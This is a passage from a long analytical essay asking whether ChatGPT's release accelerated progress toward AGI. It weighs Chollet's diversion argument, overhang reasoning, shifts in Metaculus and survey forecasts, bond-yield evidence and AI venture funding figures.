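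By July 2025 Holden Karnofsky was working at Anthropic, where he has a large financial stake through his wife, one of its founders. He said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his concerns stayed away from AI companies, because others would take up the investment and much of the talent. He wasn't revising his argument about ChatGPT, and the claim is weak evidence about 2022 because by 2025 the field had plenty of companies eager to win. Habryka had feared that ChatGPT would help create such a field.

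## The case that ChatGPT slowed progress or only changed its timing

Habryka and Christiano both assumed that putting more money and talent into language models brings AGI closer. François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argued in 2024 that it pushes AGI further away. Christiano also thought a faster start matters less than it seems, because slow spending now tends to lead to faster spending later. Even if ChatGPT did bring AGI closer, it may have done some good by getting governments and the public to pay attention sooner.

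### Language models as a diversion

Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had set AGI back by "probably like 5-10 years." He argued that it had led the top laboratories to stop publishing their research, and that it had started hype that pulled almost everyone into large language models, which he called an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He said progress was faster in 2015 and 2016, even though about a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, because they tried more directions.

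Chollet was blaming OpenAI as a whole. His complaint about hype fits ChatGPT well, but his complaint about secrecy doesn't, because OpenAI had publicly described the training method behind ChatGPT months before the launch. Mike Knoop, who runs a prize for AI research with Chollet, cited the reports on GPT-4 and Google's Gemini as examples of secrecy, and both came after ChatGPT. At most, ChatGPT gave companies a reason to hide their methods by showing how valuable those methods were.

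Chollet has a low opinion of language models because of how they learn. Training fits an enormous curve to existing data, and he argues that the model can then handle only situations close to that data. He compares this to intuition, or "System 1" thinking. For deliberate reasoning, or "System 2", he favours program synthesis, in which a computer searches through combinations of simple operations until it finds a program that fits one or two examples. The search needs very little data, but the number of combinations grows very quickly, so he would use deep learning to suggest which ones to try.

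Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist when ChatGPT came out, had also called language models an off-ramp in early 2023. He thinks human-level AI needs a model of the physical world, learned largely from video and other sensory data, and he has advised students who want to build it not to work on language models. His argument was about the direction of research, and he didn't estimate how many years of delay the diversion would cause.

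### What a setback of 5–10 years requires

The view that language models aren't enough for AGI is much easier to defend than the view that they set the field back 5–10 years. When Chollet spoke, ChatGPT had been out for 18 months and GPT-3 for four years. Even if all other AI research had stopped the day GPT-3 appeared, the field would have lost only four years by then. So at least part of his figure must be a prediction that language models would keep crowding out better ideas.

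Chollet's argument also requires that language models reduced the amount of other research, not just its share of the field. Suppose that 1,000 people work on AI and half of them are exploring alternatives to language models. If a boom brings in another 9,000 people and the share exploring alternatives falls to 5%, there are still 500 people exploring them. Chollet loosely puts the field's growth between 2015 and 2024 at a thousandfold. If so, 1% of the researchers in 2024 would be ten times as many people as the whole field had in 2015. He could answer that alternatives also need computing power, prestige and an audience, and that language models took those too.

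Finally, the case that ChatGPT slowed progress holds only if work on language models is of little use to whatever replaces them. But Chollet's own proposal gives deep learning a large role, and he told Patel that intelligence without an extensive memory would not be very useful. If AGI is a language model with a better reasoning system attached, the years spent on language models will have produced a good part of it.

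### The results of 2025 and 2026

Patel told Chollet that his more optimistic friends also thought scaling was not enough. They expected labs to add System 2 within a couple of years by using reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that ended in correct answers. Chollet thought adding System 2 was the hard part, but agreed it was an empirical question.

Chollet's own tests provide some of the best evidence. His original ARC puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one into the other. In June 2024 Knoop expected AI to need years to reach the prize's target of 85%. That December, OpenAI's o3, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, passed 85% using a very large amount of computing power. But o3 barely reached 1–2% on a harder second version, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* (2025),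 and GPT-4.5 scored zero.

Many AI experts shared Chollet's doubts at that point. The forum post *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* cites a March 2025 survey of 475 AI experts, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. However, a respondent could give that answer and still expect AGI to come from a language model with something added, as Patel's friends did.

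The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games with no instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal. In spring 2026 Chollet said that the top models scored below 1% and that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that on 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, against 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model under the same conditions. With OpenAI's own system for carrying its reasoning from one step to the next, Astra scored 99.9%.

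ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's system, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Chollet's foundation had expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games it could finish. Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his forecast for AGI closer, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

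These results don't prove that Astra's successors will reach AGI, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra meets this definition, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. But Chollet designed the tests to expose what language models lacked, and since their descendants now do this well, it is hard to see them as a dead end.

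The best defence of Chollet's view starts from how Astra played. It wrote itself compact notes in an algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade, found this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). One could argue that AI improved once it used the kind of idea that the hype had crowded out, and would otherwise have improved sooner. By ARC Prize's account, however, Astra made up the shorthand as it played, which looks more like something a language model learned to do than an alternative to language models. Still, Astra may have components besides a language model, since outsiders, as Marcus complains, know little about how it works.

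Chollet's new forecast is consistent with his old claim, since he could still believe that AGI would have come even sooner without OpenAI. But the claim gets harder to believe as the expected date gets closer. If AGI arrives in 2045, a setback of 5–10 years means it would otherwise have come between 2035 and 2040. If it arrives in 2030, it would otherwise have come between 2020 and 2025, which would require the rest of the field to have been remarkably close to AGI when ChatGPT appeared. The 5–10 year figure still circulates. In October 2026, a month after Astra's scores, Afifi-Sabet repeated it in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* and added that no language model had come close to the mark on Chollet's benchmark.

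Secrecy may still have slowed the field somewhat, because laboratories that don't publish have to rediscover each other's results. But the secrecy Chollet complained of was not complete. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a description of how it trained a reasoning model.

### Spending that catches up

An overhang is unused room for fast progress, which builds up while people underrate or underfund a technology. Christiano used this idea to argue against the proposal that safety researchers should have avoided RLHF to slow AI down. He expected that people would then have underestimated AI for longer, and that progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they realized their mistake. The same reasoning applies to holding back ChatGPT, and it doesn't require language models to be a dead end.

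In an invented example, an early chatbot makes annual spending on AI double every year from $2 billion. Without it, spending stays at $1 billion for two years, then companies notice the opportunity and quadruple spending in each of the next two years. Annual spending is the same in both cases from year 4 onward. We assume progress depends on the total spent so far.

| Year | Early path: spent that year (total) | Late path: spent that year (total) | How far the late path is behind at year's end |
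|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2bn (2) | $1bn (1) | 12 months |
| 2 | $4bn (6) | $1bn (2) | 12 months |
| 3 | $8bn (14) | $4bn (6) | 6 months |
| 4 | $16bn (30) | $16bn (22) | 3 months |
| 5 | $32bn (62) | $32bn (54) | 1.5 months |

The last column shows how long the late path needs to match the early path's total. At the end of year 5 it is $8 billion short, which it makes up in an eighth of a year at year 6's rate of $64 billion a year. If AGI requires $62 billion in total, the initial one-year delay therefore shrinks to about six weeks. If AGI requires only $6 billion, the late path has no time to catch up and the delay is the full year.

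The late path also goes from $4 billion to $16 billion in one year, while the early path takes two. This matters to Christiano because he expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. Slowing down early and speeding up late would give them less of that time and more time with weaker models. He would also rather have training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a company can't easily follow a $10 billion run with one ten times as expensive, but might be able to after a $1 billion run.

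This argument depends on spending in the two worlds eventually reaching the same level. If spending in the world with the later start also begins at $2 billion and doubles every year, but begins a year later, it stays 12 months behind forever. Companies have some reason to catch up faster than that, since chips and algorithms keep improving while they wait, so a dollar spent later buys more. But they also need power stations, chip factories and trained staff, which take time to build up however much money is available. A race between companies could also keep the gap open, if ChatGPT made them willing to spend more at every later date than they otherwise would have.

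Christiano himself expected these effects to cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of slowing down. The overhang argument is therefore a reason to lower estimates of how much ChatGPT sped up progress, but it can't show that ChatGPT slowed progress.

### An earlier start on preparation

People who worry about AGI arriving sooner usually do so because they want time to prepare. For anyone who began preparing only because of ChatGPT, the start of that time moved as well as the end:

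change in preparation time = time by which preparation starts earlier − acceleration

If GPT-4 would have alerted everyone to AI 15 weeks after ChatGPT did, as Karnofsky's argument suggests, then Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks of acceleration leaves governments with 11–14 more weeks to prepare. Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks leaves them with between seven more weeks and one fewer. Researchers who were already working on AI risk in 2022 gained no preparation time from the earlier alert, so the acceleration only reduced the time they had.

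An extra week at the start may be worth less than a week at the end. Suppose ChatGPT brought 1,000 people into safety work 15 weeks early, and 10,000 people will be doing it when AGI arrives. The early start adds 15,000 person-weeks of work, while an acceleration of four weeks removes 40,000. If Christiano is right that late safety work is the most effective, the loss is even greater. On the other hand, the first 1,000 may train the people who come later, and some tasks, such as legislation, can't go faster with more people. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from the first proposal to entry into force, so for lawmakers an early start can be worth more than a later deadline.

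Some people similarly argue that technical safety research done before anyone understood language models was mostly wasted, so the useful time for it began only when the models arrived. This is a better defence of GPT-3 than of ChatGPT, because researchers had been able to use GPT-3 since 2020.

People already disagreed in January 2023 about whether public attention would lead to regulation. Habryka worried that a race between Google and Microsoft would hinder regulation. A commenter in Christiano's thread replied that large companies often favour rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't, and that a run of startling products could make ordinary people want regulation. But one of the commenter's examples, telephone companies lobbying against net neutrality, was of large companies opposing a rule.

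Governments acted on AI in 2023. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March. Britain announced £100 million in April for a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and in November it hosted the first international summit on AI safety. In October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

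The Italian case is the only one of these that clearly depended on ChatGPT itself. The others also followed GPT-4's release, and an open letter that March called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Some regulation was under way before either was released. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the version that member governments agreed six days after ChatGPT's launch already covered general-purpose AI. China had issued rules on AI-generated media five days before the launch. ChatGPT probably changed the content and urgency of these efforts more than it changed whether they happened. Some of the results didn't last, including Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

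The evidence on safety funding is weaker. Britain's £100 million was new public money, and it came soon enough after ChatGPT's release that a connection is plausible. Private donations are harder to interpret because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks before the release. Its charitable fund had been a major new source of money for work on AI risk, so comparing donations before and after the release would mix any new interest in AI safety with the loss of one of the field's largest donors.

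## Forecast dates for AGI before and after ChatGPT

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast future events, the typical forecast date for one kind of AGI moved about 25 years earlier between spring 2022 and spring 2023. About two-thirds of that shift happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, and people often quote the answer to one as if it were the answer to the other. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) is about the easier kind of AGI. It used to be titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, which explains some of the confusion. The harder question, about the first "general AI system", opened in August 2020. The prediction market Manifold has a copy of it with the same criteria, *When will the first general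 AI system be devised, tested*.

Both questions use a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In an "adversarial" test, the judges try hard to identify the machine. A single system must meet all four criteria in a column.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test good enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
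| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on questions from many academic fields, with at least 75% in each |
| Maths or programming | Beat 75% of students on the SAT maths exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

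A typical university-educated person could easily do everything in the first column. A commenter in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) pointed out that AI had already almost solved those tasks by April 2022, and that a system that did all four still couldn't automate all human work. The second column is closer to what most people mean by AGI, but an AI that could do every office job would still fail if it couldn't put the model car together.

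### The dates for weakly general AI

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts, and the median is the date by which the crowd thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will exist. Several people recorded the median at the time, so we can follow it across ChatGPT's release. Scott Alexander reported a sudden fall in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), and a blogger logged the median in *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022). Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) gave the figures for 31 October 2022, a month before the release. After GPT-4 came out, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* compared the new medians with those of a year earlier.

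| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| October 2021 | 2047 | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| Around the start of April 2022 | October 2042 | The Decoder |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | *The end of the world is getting nearer* |
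| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | *The end of the world is getting nearer* |
| Spring 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | The Decoder |
| August 2025 or earlier | April 2027 | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | Anthony's question page |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | Metaculus |
| Later than mid-May 2026 | September 2027 | Metaculus |

The median forecast moved almost 17 years closer between the start of April 2022 and spring 2023. Nearly 14 years of that shift had happened by 19 June 2022, more than five months before ChatGPT's release. The blogger checked again nine days after the release and concluded that ChatGPT had made little difference. Hadshar's October figure gives only the year, so the median changed by between two and 14 months in the six weeks from that figure to the blogger's check.

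The median then moved almost two years earlier by spring 2023. Some of this may have been a slow reaction to ChatGPT, but GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot also came out in those months, and the dates in the table are too far apart to separate their effects.

The size of the fall also depends on the starting point. By spring 2023, the median forecast date had come 21 years closer since its peak in October 2021, but only about six years closer since August 2020, just after GPT-3 appeared. Much of the fall in 2022 reversed an earlier shift toward later dates.

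### The dates for the first general AI system

There are fewer records of forecasts for the harder question, general AI. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023) gives the median ten days after GPT-4's release. The 2038 figure below comes from *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, a forum discussion in which someone noted that the forecast date for general AI was 11 years later than the one for weakly general AI. That gap puts the forecast for weakly general AI at 2027, so the discussion probably dates from the winter of 2022–23.

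| Date of forecast | Median for the first general AI system | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| Probably winter 2022–23 | 2038 | *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* |
| 24 March 2023 | About 2033 | Chris_Leong |
| Spring 2023, after GPT-4 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| February 2025 or earlier | April 2030 | Metaculus |
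| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | Anthony's question page |
| 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| Later than mid-May 2026 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

This median moved about 17 years closer before ChatGPT's release and another eight or nine years closer in the few months after it. If the 2038 figure is from that winter, most of the second shift came after the new year, when people were expecting GPT-4 or had just seen it.

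Counting in years exaggerates changes to distant dates. Moving a forecast for AGI from 40 years away to 20 halves the expected wait, as does moving it from four years away to two. The next table gives the approximate wait in each case, taking "2028" and "2040" to mean the middle of those years.

| | Spring 2022 | 31 October 2022 | Spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 20.5 years | 5.7 years | 2.8 years |
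| First general AI system | 35 years | 17.7 years | 8.5 years |

For weakly general AI, the easier milestone, most of the change in forecasts came before ChatGPT's release. For the first general AI system, the forecast wait halved between spring and October 2022 and halved again by spring 2023, so it shrank by the same proportion after the release as before it.

### What happened in April 2022

In April 2022 the median forecast for weakly general AI fell from the 2040s to 2033 within about a week. Alexander noted that this coincided with three advances. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions, and Google announced PaLM, a large language model. The third was Chinchilla, a study and accompanying model that suggested developers had been training their models inefficiently. People who followed AI closely were therefore revising their forecasts well before the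 public could use ChatGPT.

Alexander also worried about an "information cascade", in which people copy one another's alarm instead of judging the evidence. *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) quotes the passage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, had just published a very pessimistic post, and many of Alexander's acquaintances were far more frightened than a few months earlier. Alexander didn't know whether this sort of thing affected forecasts.

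New forecasters may also have changed the median. The number of people answering the question rose from 284 to 354 in a month. If the original 284 kept their forecasts and all 70 newcomers chose dates earlier than the new median, that median would be the 177th earliest of all 354 forecasts and the 107th earliest of the original 284. The median would have moved to a date by which only 38% of the original forecasters had expected AGI, even though none of them had changed their mind. By spring 2023 there were 747 forecasters, more than double the 354.

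### The regression on LessWrong

In the comments under Chris_Leong's post, the user Gabe M plotted the median predicted date for the first general AI system over time and fitted a straight line to it. The date was moving 5.5 years earlier each year. If that continued, it would meet the current date on 9 October 2025, and AGI would arrive.

The line fits the end of the data badly. Working back from where it meets the current date, it gives the following prediction for 24 March 2023:

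2025.8 + 5.5 × (2025.8 − 2023.2) ≈ 2040

The actual median that day was about 2033. The line is too high because it is also fitted to data from 2021, when the median was rising.

The writer Gwern Branwen saw an upside-down V in the plot and suggested fitting two lines that meet at a break. He put the break around December 2021, which puzzled him because the impressive models of 2022 hadn't appeared yet. Gabe M then fitted a line to only the forecasts made from 2022 onwards. On this line, the forecast date fell by 16 years per year, which implied that AGI would arrive on 31 October 2023. The line gives a date of 2033 for forecasts made in March 2023, so it matches the recent data much better, but its prediction was even further off.

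Another commenter, dsj, thought the data were too noisy to show which month the break came in. He preferred a steep fall in early 2022 followed by a nearly level line, which gives no reason to expect AGI in 2023 or 2025. But the later medians fit this shape poorly, since the median date moved seven years earlier between 31 October 2022 and 24 March 2023.

Nobody in the thread placed the break at ChatGPT's release. Testing for one there would require a model that allows for the earlier fall and includes separate steps for ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and for GPT-4's release. Only the 15 weeks of data between the two releases could then be used to estimate ChatGPT's effect.

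A deeper problem with extending any of these lines is that a forecaster who knows their date will be 5.5 years earlier next year should move it now. The fall can continue only if good news about AI keeps surprising forecasters, or if they keep reacting too slowly to news they already have. By 9 October 2025, the forecasts had stopped falling, and later that month the median was June 2033.

### Little net change since GPT-4

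The median forecast dates have changed surprisingly little since spring 2023, even though AI companies have greatly increased their spending and released much better models. The date for weakly general AI has moved one and a half to two and a half years later, and the date for the first general AI system has varied between 2030 and 2033 without a clear trend.

Part of the move to later dates is automatic. January 2026, the old median for weakly general AI, passed with the question still open, so the median had to move later. And if someone gives AI the same chance of arriving in every future year, the expected wait never changes, so the expected date moves a year later each year. A date that stays the same therefore means the forecaster expects a shorter wait. In spring 2023 the forecast date for the first general AI system was 8.5 years away, but by late July 2026 it was about six years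 away.

ChatGPT may have had a lasting effect on the forecasts even though the medians stayed level. By spring 2023, forecasters may already have correctly expected the boom, in which case it gave them no reason to change their dates.

We shouldn't treat any of these figures as precise, because the forecasts for different questions are inconsistent. Metaculus also asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligence will arrive, and in 2026 the median answer was 28 months. The same list of forecasts put the first general AI system 38 months after weakly general AI, so superintelligence would come before general AI. Commenters on Chris_Leong's post noticed a similar contradiction in 2023. Different people answer each question, medians can't simply be subtracted, and the requirement to assemble a model car may push back the general AI date, but forecasters who thought carefully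 about both questions would probably narrow the gap.

### A tournament that ended a month before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for four months in 2022. The participants were 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, and 89 experts, only some of whom specialized in AI. They worked in teams, explained their reasoning and could win prizes for it. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, so ChatGPT could not have influenced the results.

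The tournament's test for "advanced AI" was harder than Metaculus's test for weakly general AI but easier than its test for the first general AI system. The median superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060, and the median expert expected it in 2046. On the same day, Metaculus users expected the first general AI system in 2040, 20 years before the superforecasters expected the easier achievement. Differences between groups of forecasters were larger than most of the changes that people attribute to ChatGPT.

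The institute sent the participants a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, and the median expert gave 25%. The follow-up defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy to a similar extent. This is a much more demanding definition than the one behind the earlier dates of 2060 and 2046, so the apparent move to much later dates is not evidence that ChatGPT made AGI seem further away. Some participants may also have replied before ChatGPT came out.

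One question was the same both times: what is the chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100?

| Group | Tournament, to 31 October 2022 | Follow-up, November 2022 to February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10 people) | 10% (58) |
| AI specialists | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23) |

The superforecasters' figures barely changed, and both expert figures fell, though a ChatGPT shock should have raised them. But most of the experts in the second column hadn't answered the question the first time, so the fall may only reflect the change in respondents. Some answers were also careless. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of such growth by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100, even though the chance by a later date can't be lower. The follow-up didn't reward accuracy or have participants work in teams.

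Samotsvety (2023), a group of experienced forecasters, met on 21 January 2023 to update its AGI forecasts. Hadshar reports that the group gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050. The tournament's superforecasters had given a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare AGI to exist by 2030. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in the forecasters and in what counted as AGI, since ChatGPT had been out for only seven weeks and could hardly explain it.

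### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers several times. Her first survey, in 2016, drew 352 replies, according to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2061 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

AI Impacts asked again in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and in October 2023. The 738 researchers in the 2022 survey gave a date of 2060, almost the same as six years earlier. The 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey gave 2047. The forecast date for AI writing simple Python code also moved earlier, from about 2027 to 2025, even though AI could arguably do this already.

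These surveys are better evidence of a shift after ChatGPT than the Metaculus questions are. The 2022 survey came after DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla, which had already changed forecasts on Metaculus. Yet the date researchers gave had barely changed since 2016. They seem to have caught up after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. This fits Christiano's view that ChatGPT's release made many people notice progress that a smaller number had already seen.

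However, the 13-year change spans more than a year of events, including the release of GPT-4, and the 2023 survey included authors from more conferences. The wording of the question also affected the answers more than the survey year did. When AI Impacts asked the similar-sounding question of when machines could fully automate every occupation, the answer was 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. Those dates are 104 and 69 years later than the answers about tasks.

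### Bond prices

A survey costs nothing to answer carelessly, so some economists prefer to look at what investors do with their money. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. If they lend less, borrowers have to offer more interest. In a simple economic model,

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (a constant × expected growth)

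The real rate is the interest rate after inflation, and the constant measures how much less people value extra money as they get richer. If the constant is 1, an extra percentage point of expected annual growth adds one point to the rate. News that AGI is closer than expected should therefore raise long-term interest rates, whether people expect AGI to go well or badly.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this decline means that investors came to expect slower growth or to consider extreme outcomes less likely.

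The study starts too late to cover ChatGPT's own release, and bond prices respond to many things besides AI models. GPT-4, for example, came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when investors were rushing into government bonds and pushing interest rates down. With so few releases, one such coincidence can change the average a lot. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each new model convinced investors that AGI was much closer.

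### From a shift in forecasts to an acceleration

The 13-year shift in AGI forecasts after ChatGPT could reflect what forecasters learned about AI progress, without ChatGPT having sped up that progress. In autumn 2026, for example, METR, a group that tests advanced AI systems, published a report that led many people, including Christiano, to reconsider their dates. The report described AI progress but did not cause it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of these people were only correcting an earlier failure to update their forecasts.

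A hypothetical forecaster thinks AGI needs 100 units of progress, that AI has reached 20, and that the field adds four units a year, so she expects AGI in 20 years. Then she tries ChatGPT and realizes that AI had already reached 40, so she now expects AGI in 15 years. Her forecast moved five years earlier because she corrected her estimate of AI's progress, even though AI itself had not changed.

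Next she hears that investors are putting much more money into the field, and she decides that the field will now add five units a year. The remaining 60 units will take 12 years, so her forecast moves another three years earlier. This shift does reflect faster progress, but ChatGPT isn't responsible for all of it. If another chatbot would have attracted the same money six months later, the field would have added two units in those six months and then needed 11.6 years for the other 58. AGI would have arrived in 12.1 years instead of 12. ChatGPT has therefore shifted her forecast by eight years and brought AGI about five weeks closer.

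#### What people had underestimated

There is good evidence that forecasters had underestimated existing AI. In mid-2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best AI scores on two difficult tests as of June 2022. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reports that they expected 57% on a test covering many academic subjects and about 13% on competition maths problems. The actual scores were 68% and 50%. These results came months before ChatGPT's release, and the models would have been just as capable without it.

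People who had already used language models also had less to learn from ChatGPT. One wrote soon after its release that ChatGPT hadn't changed their forecast date for AGI much but had made an early AGI "feel a lot more real".

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and AI experts had again underestimated it, superforecasters by more. If forecasters usually underestimate progress, any event that makes them reconsider will be followed by earlier AGI dates, whether or not it speeds up AI progress.

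#### What people expected companies to spend

Forecasters had also underestimated future investment. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost $100–180 million. Planned Obsolescence predicted in 2023 that a training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Anyone who raised their spending estimates similarly after ChatGPT would have had good reason to forecast an earlier date for AGI.

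This part of a forecast shift comes closest to measuring acceleration, but it still combines two reasons for revising a forecast. Some forecasters may have thought that ChatGPT caused companies to spend more, while others may have realized that companies would have spent more anyway.

### Data that could separate the explanations

The easiest place to start would be for Metaculus to compare the same users' AGI dates on 29 November 2022, in mid-December and just before GPT-4's release, leaving out anyone who joined later. If these users' dates barely changed while the overall median moved earlier, new users caused the shift. The sample would need to exclude forecasts that users had stopped updating, because they look the same as forecasts that users still held.

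Conditional forecasts would help to separate ChatGPT's effect on expected spending from its effect on beliefs about how well AI works. Before the release, researchers could have asked people, "If the largest training run of 2027 costs $1 billion, when will AGI arrive?" and then asked the same people again afterwards. If their overall date moved but this answer didn't, they had changed their minds about spending. If both moved by the same amount, they had learnt something about how well AI worked. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted the cost of training runs and the date of advanced AI, but not the date given a particular cost.

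It would also help to know which forecasters had used GPT-3 or its successors before November 2022. If ChatGPT mainly showed people what AI could already do, forecasters with no experience of language models should have changed their forecasts much more than those who used them every week. If it mainly changed expectations about investment, both groups should have changed their forecasts, since neither had foreseen the surge in investment.

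Even perfect forecast records would measure only beliefs about acceleration. To learn whether those beliefs were right, we need to know how much money and talent followed ChatGPT's release and how much would have arrived anyway.

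## Venture funding and the movement of people into AI

Private investors put 8% less money into AI companies in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, than in 2022, but several times more into generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other material). Rising interest rates were hurting startups of every kind at the time, so judging ChatGPT's effect on investment requires comparing AI with other industries as well as with its own past.

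### Private investment from 2019 to 2025

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a yearly series, compiled by the data company Quid, that tracks private financing of AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Most of this financing is venture capital, which is money that specialist funds invest in young private companies in return for shares. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reprints the index's counts of newly funded AI companies up to 2024.

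| Year | Private investment in AI | Change on previous year | Newly funded AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $58.2bn | – | 1,198 |
| 2020 | $73.8bn | +27% | 1,406 |
| 2021 | $145.4bn | +97% | 1,876 |
| 2022 | $113.0bn | −22% | 1,601 |
| 2023 | $104.3bn | −8% | 1,891 |
| 2024 | $151.5bn | +45% | 2,049 |
| 2025 | $344.7bn | +128% | 3,499 |

Investment peaked in 2021 and didn't pass that level until 2024. The number of newly funded companies recovered sooner, but in 2023 it had only returned to its 2021 level.

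It is hard to say whether the later figures are above trend, because that depends on which years set the trend. Stanford HAI also publishes a broader total that includes acquisitions, minority stakes and share offerings. That total grew by about 39% a year from 2013 to 2019, from $14.6 billion to $103.3 billion. At that rate it would have reached about $730 billion in 2025, but it reached $582 billion. By that standard, ChatGPT didn't lift investment above trend. But the total fell by about a quarter a year between 2021 and 2023, and the recovery looks far above a trend based on those years. Neither period is a good guide, since small markets rarely keep growing at 39% a year, and low interest rates during the pandemic had inflated the 2021 figure.

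Funding for generative AI shows a much clearer trend break, or sudden change in level or growth rate. Our World in Data (2024) put it at $22.4 billion in 2023, nearly nine times as much as in 2022 and about 25 times as much as in 2019. Those ratios imply that funding grew roughly 40% a year between 2019 and 2022, from about $0.9 billion to $2.5 billion. At that rate, it would have reached only about $3.5 billion in 2023.

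Some of the jump may come from relabelling. Quid identifies generative AI companies from keywords and industry tags, and Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2026) notes that this method can misclassify some of them. A company that added a chatbot to its product in 2023 might have entered the category without changing its main business.

Figures from later editions of the index can't simply be added to this series. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) gave $33.9 billion for 2024, an increase of 18.7%. The 2026 edition gives $170.9 billion for 2025 and describes the increase as "over 200%", but an increase from $33.9 billion would be about 400%, so Quid has probably revised its 2024 figure upwards.

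These series also exclude what public companies spend on their own research and data centres, so they omit the part of Habryka's $10 billion that he expected Google to redirect from its own resources.

### The slump of 2023

Startups often take many years to make a profit, so investors value them less when interest rates rise. A profit of $1 billion ten years from now is worth about $905 million today at an interest rate of 1%, but only $614 million at 5%. Higher rates also let investors earn a decent return from government bonds without the risk of investing in startups.

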